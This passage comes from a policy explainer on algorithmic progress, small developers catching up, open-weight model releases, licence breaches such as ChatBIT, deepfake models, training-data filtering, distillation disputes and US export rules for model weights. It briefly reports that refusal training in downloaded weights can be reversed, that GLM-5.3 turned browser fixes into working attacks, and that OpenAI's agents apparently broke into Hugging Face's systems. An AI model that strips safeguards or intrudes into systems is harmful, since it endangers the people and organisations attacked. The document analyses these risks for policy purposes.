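The number k is how much a developer gains from more compute without changing its methods, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, the researchers needed models of different sizes that a developer had built in the same way. They had suitable data for only three generations of Meta's Llama models, 12 models in all, which gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so:

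g = exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Small changes in k have a large effect on this result. Llama 2 alone gives about 4, Llama 3.1 gives about 20, and the range across all three families is 1 to 50. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates more directly how fast the compute needed to reach a given ability fell. For each of several scores on a general index of ability, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the score with less compute than any before them. The median decline across the scores is a factor of 16 a year, and an average that gives more weight to scores with better data is about 60. The post's overall estimate, which also takes account of earlier research, is 20.

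Epoch AI reviews all of this work in its post and gives a best guess of 10. The table applies each central figure to the GPT-4 example.

| Estimate | What it covers | g | Range | Wait, better methods only | Wait, with cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 3 | 1.8–5.3 | 6.9 years | 5.3 years |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Leading models, mostly pre-training | 6 | 1–50 | 4.2 years | 3.6 years |
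| Epoch AI | All training | 10 | 2–50 | 3.3 years | 2.9 years |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models | 20 | 2–200 | 2.5 years | 2.3 years |

The uncertainty within each estimate matters at least as much as the differences between estimates. Under MIRI's range, better methods alone would bring GPT-4's level within the small developer's budget in between 17 months and 11 years.

### Why the estimates differ

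Part of the gap is because the researchers measure different things. Frontier progress is how much improved methods help someone trying to do what nobody has done before. Catch-up progress is how quickly others can repeat it with less compute. Catch-up is likely to be faster because they know the goal is achievable and can train on the first model's outputs, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. MIRI counts these savings, while the main estimate by Ho, Denain and colleagues leaves out models known to be distilled. But distillation does not explain the whole difference, because their figure stays at about 5 when they include those models.

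Catch-up progress is the better guide to what small developers can do. But the usual figures leave out the compute used to train the teacher model, and that model's owner may refuse access. The full version of MIRI's post mentions a report that Anthropic cut OpenAI's employees off from its Claude models.

The choice of test also affects how efficient newer models appear. They may have had more practice on the kinds of question that benchmarks contain, which makes them look more efficient than they are in ordinary use. Many also reason at length before answering, so users pay for compute that the developer saved in training. The target score can change the result too. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that in image recognition, an easy target makes better methods look unimportant, because older programs could also reach it with a little more compute. With a hard target,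 better methods seem to account for almost all of the progress.

The data are also sparse. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated to a year, that is a rate of 5¹², or about 240 million times. MIRI's results for single scores range from 2 to about 30,000 times a year. After critics suggested that two unusually inefficient models explained the results, MIRI removed them. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44, but the median stayed at 16.

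The lower estimates are also doubtful. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which is untrue. Parker Whitfill, who has made his own estimates, argued that correcting this could cut the estimated rate of progress to as little as a ninth. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three figures between 3 and 4 a year. One is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another comes from the price of running models, so their agreement is weak evidence about the cost of training.

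GPT-4 scores just above 20 on the index, so the most useful figure for the worked example may be the fall in compute needed to score 20, which MIRI reports only in its detailed results. That compute fell by a factor of 8.6 a year between March 2023 and July 2025, or about 150-fold in 28 months. If the trend continued, a developer with 10²² FLOP would match GPT-4 about three and a half years after its release, even without cheaper hardware. This applies only to the abilities the index tests, and the first models to reach that level with so little compute probably learned a good deal from larger ones.

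### Gains that appear only at large scale

All of these estimates treat an improvement as equally useful to everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by swapping out the newer components of a small modern language model one at a time and measuring how much extra compute it then needed to reach the same score. Most of the components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the move from an older type of network called an LSTM, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, the total was less than 100, whereas the estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implies 22,000 for 2012 to 2023.

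To look for the missing gains, the researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The Transformer is the design behind nearly all current language models. At an easy target an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer, but at a harder one it needed 29 times as much. The advantage grew with scale. Extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount for a notable model in 2023, the trend gave a total gain of about 3,360, made up of:

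- **352** from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers
- **3.7** from a better division of compute between a larger model and more training data, which researchers worked out in 2022
- **2.6** from everything else

The first two depend on scale and account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same inventions yield only about a 20-fold gain. Over eleven years, that averages a factor of 1.3 a year, which is slower than the improvement in hardware.

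A small developer gets less from the performance effect than a large one. Adopting every major invention of the period would give someone with a single chip a modest improvement and a company with thousands of chips an enormous one. Small-scale experiments may also miss the best new ideas, because a method that works well only with a lot of compute can look ordinary in them.

The waiting-time formula is also less reliable if its value of g comes from the years when Transformers were replacing LSTMs, because that value may be a poor guide to progress since then. GPT-4 was already a Transformer, so the gain from replacing LSTMs cannot make its capabilities any cheaper to reproduce. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues show how much the starting point matters with a series of ever-larger Transformers that use only part of the network for each piece of text. These models become 63% more efficient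 every year when compared with LSTMs, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so by that comparison their yearly progress is zero.

MIRI's figures show that training a model to GPT-4's level has become much cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that most of the recent progress has come from better data rather than new algorithms. Developers now filter web pages heavily and use existing models to write training examples for the tasks they care about. Epoch AI is not certain that these methods explain all of the progress, but if they do, small developers owe much of their wider access to large developers, whose models write the examples.

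The experiments were small. The largest Transformer had 29 million weights, and the researchers extrapolated their results by about five orders of magnitude to reach the figure for 2023, which Epoch AI calls heroic. A slightly different slope would change the totals a lot, and more careful tuning might have improved the LSTMs' results. The researchers did not test changes in data or anything invented after 2023. Their evidence that Transformers gain more at larger scale is stronger than their evidence for the exact factor of 352.

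### The "meek models" argument

Three of the same researchers had earlier argued that small developers would eventually catch up. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, base their case on diminishing returns. They measure a model by its loss, which is high when the model predicts text badly, and relate it to training compute:

L = 1070 × C⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵ + 1.7

No amount of compute can remove the last 1.7, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The rest shrinks by about 30% each time compute grows tenfold, so each further tenfold increase brings a smaller improvement.

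They compare a leading company with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000 on a training run. Both start with the same compute, about 10²⁰ FLOP. Both benefit as hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms by 2.8, but the company also multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year. Under these assumptions, the gap between the company's loss and the developer's higher loss grows to about 0.20 after 3.3 years and then shrinks. After ten years the company is spending around $340 million on a run and the gap is 0.09, falling to 0.03 after fifteen years.

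The result depends more on the rate of diminishing returns than on the exact growth rates. If the company stops increasing its budget after five years, the gap hardly changes, because both developers are already close to the limit. But using an older estimate of the rate of diminishing returns moves the peak from about three years to about ten.

If the argument is right, governments have a limited period in which the most capable models belong to a few visible companies, and rules based on training compute would become less effective after that.

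Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson also describe how their conclusion could fail. A small difference in loss may conceal a large difference in ability. For example, few words in a large body of text depend on arithmetic, so being unable to add barely raises a model's loss but makes it much less useful. Long tasks magnify small differences. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 50-step task in about 61% of attempts, while one that is right 95% of the time will finish in 8%. Competition can also magnify them, because a rival with more compute can look for situations that the weaker model handles badly.

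More fundamentally, the formula describes models that learn to imitate a fixed body of human text. A developer can also train a model by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, or on data from other models. The model may then learn things that imitating that text would never have taught it, and the 1.7 is no longer the relevant limit.

The later experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues weaken another assumption, that algorithms improve by a factor of 2.8 a year for the $1,000 developer as well as for the company. If the small developer's factor were 2, the gap after ten years would be 0.16 instead of 0.09, and it would still close, but much later.

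### What has happened by 2026

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson looked for convergence between low-cost models and the best ones in the data available in 2025, and called the evidence inconclusive. Models that were cheap to run had come much closer to the best ones on a demanding test of knowledge, but that concerns the price of using a model that someone else has trained. The only guide to training cost was a rough one, the number of weights, and by that measure the gap appeared to be constant or growing.

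Their formula starts in 2017, when $1,000 was enough to train a leading model, and predicts a gap in loss of about 0.1 by 2026, half of its peak. In January 2026, nanochat's $73 run produced a model at the level of GPT-2. A $1,000 run would have about 14 times as much compute, which is still tens of thousands of times less than the estimate for GPT-4, and nothing suggests that it would come close to today's leading models in ability. Either the gains in algorithms have not reached developers at this scale, or a gap of 0.1 in loss matters far more than it sounds.

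Benchmark results behave differently from loss. On the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built, capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, with no sign of a limit. A company that multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year would gain 0.21 units a year on a rival with a fixed budget, for as long as it could keep paying. For comparison, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are 0.56 units apart. Progress in the leading models has also sped up, from 0.35 units a year before April 2024 to 0.69 afterwards.

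Even if returns to compute are diminishing, the leading developers may keep improving in other ways. Epoch AI observed in 2026 that capabilities had risen over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments in which models learn by trial and error. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson said this kind of training could invalidate their argument. A developer with $1,000 cannot pay for such data and has to rely on what larger developers release.

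## Open-weight models and the loss of developer control

In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its V4-Pro model. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost about $18 million at nanochat's price per FLOP. Anyone can download the weights and run them with free software, which requires little of the skill that Leahy spent months acquiring.

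DeepSeek is a large and visible company, but once it publishes a model, anyone can decide what to do with it. How far this weakens rules on developers depends on how much control they keep after release and how capable the downloadable models are.

### What a developer gives up

When a company keeps a model on its own servers, every request passes through them. The company can look for misuse, block dangerous requests with separate filters, close customers' accounts, fix weaknesses or switch the model off. A regulator can order it to do any of these things. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. People can then copy the weights, share them and run them on private machines that nobody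 monitors.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) notes that a release has no "undo" function. Deleting the weights from the original website does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. A developer who discovers a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it, and people who want to exploit the flaw have a good reason to keep the old one.

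A downloaded model keeps only the safeguards built into its weights. The usual one is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. According to AISI, people who have the weights can often reverse it easily.

This makes testing before release both more important and less reliable. An evaluator testing a hosted model examines more or less what customers will use, but other people may change an open-weight model after it is tested. Seger and colleagues therefore recommend that developers assess what a model could do after someone else fine-tunes it, as well as what it does at release. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models concentrates on safeguards, documentation and warnings before release because developers will struggle to monitor open-weight models afterward.

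### How far open models trail closed ones

Rules on closed models can keep a new capability out of general circulation only until an open-weight model has it too. Defenders can use this interval, called the adaptation buffer, to fix software or prepare in other ways. Several groups have tried to measure its length, and their estimates depend on what they compare.

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured this with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag for that day is the time since that date.

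"Significantly" here refers to the statistical uncertainty in the index scores. The researchers recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. When they required its central score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, has a central score of 151.6. This is higher than the score of GPT-5 (150.0), released in August 2025, but lower than that of Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released that November.

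Epoch AI thinks its figure may still be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to do well on the public ones. Closed laboratories also do not release some of their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post that compares the two kinds of test, concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private testers may use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting can lower the scores, making the gap look larger than it is.

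In July 2026, AISI looked only at cyber capabilities. It gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software weaknesses, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran longer exercises on simulated company networks. In the one it describes most fully, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

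In 2025 the lag on AISI's tests had been six to ten months, so the gap seemed to be closing. Later results make this less certain. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. The British and American institutes then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months, based on the newer GLM-5.3.

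Many of the best open-weight models are too large for a home computer. To find out what an individual can run, Epoch AI considered models that fit on one gaming graphics card, the Nvidia RTX 5090, at a price of under $2,500. The limit is the card's memory of about 29.8 GiB (a GiB is slightly more than a billion bytes). In compressed form, a weight takes up about 0.54 bytes, so a model with 40 billion weights needs about 20.1 GiB. The text that the model is working on takes another 6.6, and other software about 2:

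20.1 + 6.6 + 2.0 = 28.7 GiB

A model of this size just fits. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, a larger open-weight model from 2025, would need about 118 GiB for its 235 billion weights alone.

In August 2025, the models that could run on one graphics card trailed the most advanced models by six to seven and a half months on standard tests. They trailed by just over a year on LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Epoch AI warns that developers are especially likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the longer lag may be closer to what a user would notice.

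| Estimate | What the researchers compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, allowing for uncertainty in scores | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, central scores only | 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Models that run on one gaming card | 6–12 months |

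People who want to run a model too large for their own graphics card usually have to rent hardware or pay a company that hosts the model. The host can keep records and refuse customers, much as a closed developer can. Some control over the largest open-weight models therefore remains, although a customer who dislikes one host's rules can look for another.

These figures do not show that a half-year lag makes an open-weight model safe. If a danger depends on a fixed level of capability, the lag only delays when people can download a model that reaches it. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A better closed model existed, but that would not have protected users still waiting for the fixes.

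### Llama and China's military

Developers can attach a licence to their weights, but it works only if someone can enforce it. Pomfret and Pang's November 2024 Reuters report, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, described an open breach of such a licence. That June, six researchers had published a paper about ChatBIT, a military chatbot they had built on Meta's Llama 2 13B, a 13-billion-weight model. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the People's Liberation Army's leading research body.

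The researchers fine-tuned the model to gather intelligence and give information to commanders. They hoped to use later versions for planning, training and command decisions. Meta's licence forbade military use, warfare and espionage. The company told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised, but it had few means of stopping it because it did not host the model for the researchers and had no account to close. Reuters found the project because the researchers had published their work.

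ChatBIT was one of several such cases. Two researchers at a Chinese state aviation company described using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming electronic equipment in the air, and another paper described using Llama to process data for the police.

The case is much better evidence that licences are weak than that Llama gave the Chinese army a useful weapon. The researchers used only 100,000 military dialogue records, which Meta's head of AI research, Joelle Pineau, called "a drop in the ocean" compared with the data used to train most such models. They claimed that ChatBIT outperformed models about 90% as capable as ChatGPT-4, but did not define capability or say whether anyone had put the system into service. Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do. On Epoch AI's index, the chat version of Llama 2 13B scores 105, while the original GPT-4 scores 126.

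In the same month as the Reuters report, Meta changed its policy to make an exception for American government agencies, allowing them to use its models, according to RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore. Meta could not enforce the prohibition against China.

### Deepfake models on public websites

The Llama case involved state institutions, which have the money and staff to find alternatives. *Deepfakes on Demand*, a University of Oxford study, shows what happens when many ordinary users can adapt a model. In it, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) looked for downloadable image models fine-tuned to depict a particular real person.

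They used metadata, such as names, descriptions, tags and download counts, from two model-sharing websites, Hugging Face and Civitai, so they did not need to generate any images. They found almost 35,000 such models, most of them on Civitai. People had downloaded them just under 15 million times since November 2022, an average of more than 400 downloads each.

The researchers then examined more than 2,000 of the models in detail. All came from two families of open-weight image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, and 96% targeted women. The targets ranged from celebrities to Instagram users with small followings. The metadata indicated that many of the makers intended their models to produce sexual images of people without their consent.

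The websites' terms prohibited such material, but Hawkins and colleagues found loopholes and poor enforcement. Download counts do not measure how many people used the models or how many images they made. But the study covers only what people posted publicly on two websites, which the researchers think is a fraction of the whole.

This case fits the argument against rules on developers far better than ChatBIT does. The users are numerous and hard to identify, and the models are small. Even so, regulators have something to aim at, because Civitai is a company with a public website. It can remove a model and make it harder to find, although copies remain on users' computers. (Criminal law can also apply to the person who makes or shares an image, whatever model they used.)

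Hosted services can produce such images too, but they are open to pressure that can't be applied to a file on a private computer. Apple, for example, threatened to remove Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, from its App Store over sexualised deepfakes, according to a news report listed in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the tools behind non-consensual intimate images.

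### Filtering the training data

If users can undo safeguards added at the end of training, developers could instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested this approach with knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. The team included researchers from AISI and from EleutherAI, the group that grew out of the volunteers' chat server.

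Their filter first ran a quick search for documents containing suspicious terms, then used a trained classifier to select which of these to remove. Filtering added less than 1% to the training compute. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch, some on filtered and some on unfiltered data, and compared the results.

The filtered models did much worse on test questions about biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. More importantly, the filtered models substantially resisted hostile fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. Earlier safeguards had usually failed after a few dozen steps. Filtering did more than ten times as well as the existing methods the researchers compared it with.

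Models trained on filtered data could still use the missing information when researchers included it in the prompt, so a model connected to a search engine might recover much of what the filter had removed. Filtering may still help against people who don't know what to look for or cannot judge what they find.

The experiment also used small models and a fairly distinct body of knowledge. Cyber capabilities would probably be harder to remove, because a model learns to attack software partly by learning how software works, which users want it to know. Filtering doesn't help with weights that are already public, and it only happens if the developer is willing to do it. But it gives regulators something specific to require before release, while the developer still has full control.

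### The dispute over distillation

Developers of closed models also have less control than they would like. Any customer can collect a closed model's outputs and use them to train another model, a process called distillation. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones. The practice is disputed when developers distil a competitor's model without permission, sometimes to produce a model that they then give away.

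Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use outputs to develop competing models. In February 2026 Anthropic made a more detailed allegation, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic argued that models copied in this way may lack the original's safeguards, and that they make China's laboratories look less dependent on American technology than they are.

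DeepSeek had answered the earlier accusation in material published with its R1 paper in the journal *Nature* in September 2025. It said its base model was trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that it had not deliberately added text written by other models. It acknowledged that some of the pages contained answers from OpenAI's models, so its own model might have learned from them indirectly. This is plausible, because people post a great deal of AI-written text online, but it does not address Anthropic's later claims about fraudulent accounts. Outsiders can't easily check those claims because Anthropic holds the account records.

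Other critics accused the American companies of hypocrisy, because OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their own models on large amounts of other people's writing without asking, and authors and publishers had sued them over it. The companies' legal position is also weaker than the word "theft" suggests. A customer who breaks the terms of service has broken a contract, but purely machine-written text generally has no copyright in the United States.

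It is hard to tell how much distillation shortens the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones. If the effect is large, a laboratory with closed models could lengthen the lag by checking its customers more carefully. But distillation cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek still needed a very large training run and a team of hundreds. Distillation may also transfer some abilities better than others. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weakness at cyber attacks. That would make sense if closed models refuse many such requests, because their outputs would then contain few useful examples to train on.

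### Marginal risk

Showing that someone can misuse an open-weight model is not enough to show that its release made the world more dangerous. The person might have done the same thing with a search engine, an older model or a closed service. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed that researchers measure marginal risk, which is the harm that a release adds to what people could already do:

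marginal risk = risk with the open model − risk without it

Their test has six steps. The researcher first names a particular threat, including who would carry it out and how, then estimates the risk that exists without open models and describes the defences already in place. The researcher next looks for evidence of the risk that open models add, considers how easily society could defend itself against that added risk, and states the assumptions behind the answer. When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to existing studies of misuse, they found that much of the research did not compare the risk with and without open models and could not establish the size of the marginal risk.

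The test gives different results for the two cases above. Llama 2 probably added little to what China's military could do, because the Chinese companies Alibaba and 01.AI had released open-weight models by the end of 2023, well before the ChatBIT paper. Epoch AI's index scores Alibaba's Qwen-14B at 112 and 01.AI's Yi-34B at 117, compared with 105 for Llama 2 13B. The deepfake models probably added a lot, because people could already fake photographs by hand but needed time and skill for each one, while anyone who downloads one of these models can produce as many as they like.

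How much an open-weight model adds to the risk of cyber attacks depends on what the attacker could use instead. Closed models are more capable, but their developers may notice an attacker and close the account, so an open-weight model may add risk even when it is weaker. It may also be cheaper. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task at advertised prices, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5, on tasks that both models solved every time.

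Comparing each new open-weight model only with the one before it can mislead, because the baseline keeps moving. If each model raises a risk by 5% over the previous one, each developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, but after ten releases the risk has risen by 63%. Evaluators can avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do before any open-weight model was available.

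Researchers also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues object to restrictions based on risks that nobody has compared with those of the alternatives. *Beyond the Binary* accepts that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but argues that developers and governments should not wait for it before acting, because they cannot recall a released model that turns out to be dangerous.

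### The case for openness

Users benefit from the permanence that worries regulators. AISI notes that people can run an open-weight model without sending data to its developer, and can build on it knowing that nobody will change or withdraw it. When the American government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026, a foreign company that relied on them could lose access, but a company with its own copy of an open-weight model could keep using it.

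Researchers also need weights for work they cannot do through a chat window, such as studying how a model represents information internally. AISI uses open-weight models for some of its safety research. Seger and colleagues accept that openness has helped outsiders examine AI systems, sped up progress and spread control beyond a few companies. They argue that developers can pursue some of these aims with less risk, for instance by giving approved researchers and auditors deeper access to a closed model. This would help with scrutiny, but the developer would normally choose who gets access, and it would do less for competitors and people who want independence from the developer.

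Most evidence that open-weight models bring economic benefits is indirect. *Beyond the Binary* cites large estimates of the benefits of open science and open-source software, but finds few studies of open-weight models. AISI's prices suggest that users can save a lot when an open-weight model is good enough for their purpose.

The sharpest disagreement is about whether openness helps attackers or defenders more. Seger and colleagues agree that public code has favoured defenders in ordinary software, because many people can find and repair faults. They expect advanced models to be different, because researchers need a lot of time to find a model's flaws, may not know how to repair them, and cannot make users install the repair. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, offers a counterexample from his own company, which used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its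 systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Delangue says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week and a hospital cannot.

A developer who is unsure about this balance can release a model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, to give defenders time to prepare. Seger and colleagues recommend such caution for some highly capable models, which may become safe to publish later. But waiting achieves little if another developer publishes a similar model in the meantime. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro all come from Chinese companies, so an American or European rule that delayed only domestic releases would not stop people from downloading them.

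## Legal exemptions for published and open-source AI

American and European lawmakers have mostly not tried to stop developers from publishing models. American export law does not cover most information that is already public, and the EU's AI Act exempts open-source developers from some of its requirements. A developer can therefore lawfully avoid some rules by giving its work away. To qualify, it must make the model available to everyone, including regulators.

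### How American export law treats published work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which set out when goods, software and technical information need an export licence. The regulations give BIS authority only over items that are "subject to the EAR". Whether such an item needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

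Almost everything in the United States is subject to the EAR, as are American products abroad. But BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* excludes information and software that are published, result from fundamental research, appear in public patents, or are taught in a university's catalogue courses. A course such as Stanford's *Language Modeling from Scratch* falls under two of these exclusions, since Stanford teaches it to enrolled students and also posts the lectures online.

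If a university laboratory trains a language model and plans to post the weights, code and a paper on a public website, its legal position changes as the project goes on.

At the start, a chip company might lend the laboratory confidential design information. The research exclusion does not cover this information, because it applies to what research produces, not to controlled technology supplied for the work. It does not cover the chips either, because they are goods.

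Until the code and weights are public, the laboratory relies on the fundamental research exclusion. BIS defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and on which they have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national-security reasons. As long as the laboratory intends to publish, it can share the unfinished model with a foreign student without this counting as a deemed export (a release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States).

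A laboratory keeps the exclusion if a company that pays for the research reads the paper in advance to check that it does not reveal the company's own secrets, or asks for a short delay to protect a patent. If the contract lets the company block publication altogether, the laboratory is no longer free to publish and loses the exclusion until the restriction expires or the company lifts it.

When the paper is ready, the researchers can send it to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers and conference organisers. BIS already treats this as publication if the researchers intend to make the work public once it is accepted. The rule covers datasets and algorithms as well as manuscripts.

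Finally, the laboratory posts everything. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online copy of federal regulations, unclassified technology or software is published when the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on an open website is enough, and the laboratory doesn't have to check who the downloaders are or where they live.

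If the university instead keeps the weights and sells access to them, the weights become subject to the EAR, even though the model and any dangerous capabilities it has are unchanged.

The exclusion can make it legally simpler to post a model's weights for everyone, which cannot be undone, than to share them only with approved researchers. Seger and colleagues recommended the more careful approach of giving approved researchers deeper access to a model without publishing it. A laboratory that does this restricts further distribution, so it probably cannot claim to have published the weights. It would have to rely on another exclusion or check whether it needs a licence for each foreign recipient.

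Some legal duties remain after publication. The exclusion applies to items, but the EAR also covers activities, such as an American helping a foreign nuclear, missile or biological weapons programme. A professor who has lawfully posted a model could still break the law by helping such a programme use it.

BIS has also made exceptions to the exclusion itself. Some published encryption software is still subject to the EAR, and so are files that a machine can use directly to make a gun or its frame, even after someone has posted them on the internet. Encryption source code on a disk can be subject to the regulations even though the same code printed in a book is not.

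Weights are more like the gun file than a textbook, since a computer can use them without anyone understanding them. The exceptions show that BIS could write a similar one for weights, although constitutional protection for free speech might limit its scope. BIS had the opportunity to write one in January 2025 and chose not to.

### The control on closed weights

That month, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also added model weights to the list of controlled items, under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. The new entry covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. In *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the law firm Perkins Coie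 estimated that this was about double the compute used to train the most advanced models of the time, so the control applied to future models.

A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights to any other country. Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 close allies could have used an exception if they stored the weights in a facility that met specified security standards. BIS would normally have refused applications to send the weights to anyone else.

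The control also covered weights that foreign companies produced abroad, if they had trained the model on advanced chips subject to American rules. In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), the law firm Gibson Dunn called the scope of this provision "breathtaking", since most advanced chips depend on American technology somewhere in their production. The firm doubted that BIS could enforce this provision or that foreign developers would know about it.

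Any of these developers could have avoided the control by publishing the weights, because the entry excluded models that were "published" in the same sense as the university's. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the rule did not "in any way inhibit" the publication of open weights. BIS (2025) added that its security conditions for data centres abroad did not apply to the intentional publication of weights, data or code.

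BIS justified the exemption in its official announcement, quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on LessWrong. It judged that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, reported that the exemption rested on three factors, including a belief that closed models were better. BIS could have reconsidered if open-weight models had caught up with closed ones, or had become dangerous enough for the risks to outweigh the benefits.

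Two further provisions dealt with the boundary between open and closed models. One covered a company that downloads an open-weight model, trains it further and keeps the result secret. BIS would control the new weights only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. Suppose the original took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the company adds 3 × 10²⁵:

3 × 10²⁵ / (9 × 10²⁵ + 3 × 10²⁵) = 25%

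The company could add up to that much extra training without a licence. At nanochat's price per FLOP, this would cost about $55 million, so ordinary fine-tuning would never have come close to the limit.

The other provision excluded closed models that were weaker than the best open-weight model. If matching the best open-weight model took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, closed models trained with less than that would be exempt, even if they exceeded the original threshold. This makes sense because guarding weights achieves little when a rival can download something as good. But it also let any developer, including a Chinese one, loosen an American control by publishing a better open-weight model.

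*The Open Weight Paradox* concludes that the exemptions made the control "largely symbolic", which is too strong. The best closed models have stayed several months ahead of the open ones, and a government might reasonably want to keep the closed models' weights from being copied to a hostile country during that time. The control could have helped with that, though it could not have slowed the spread of capabilities that another developer was willing to give away.

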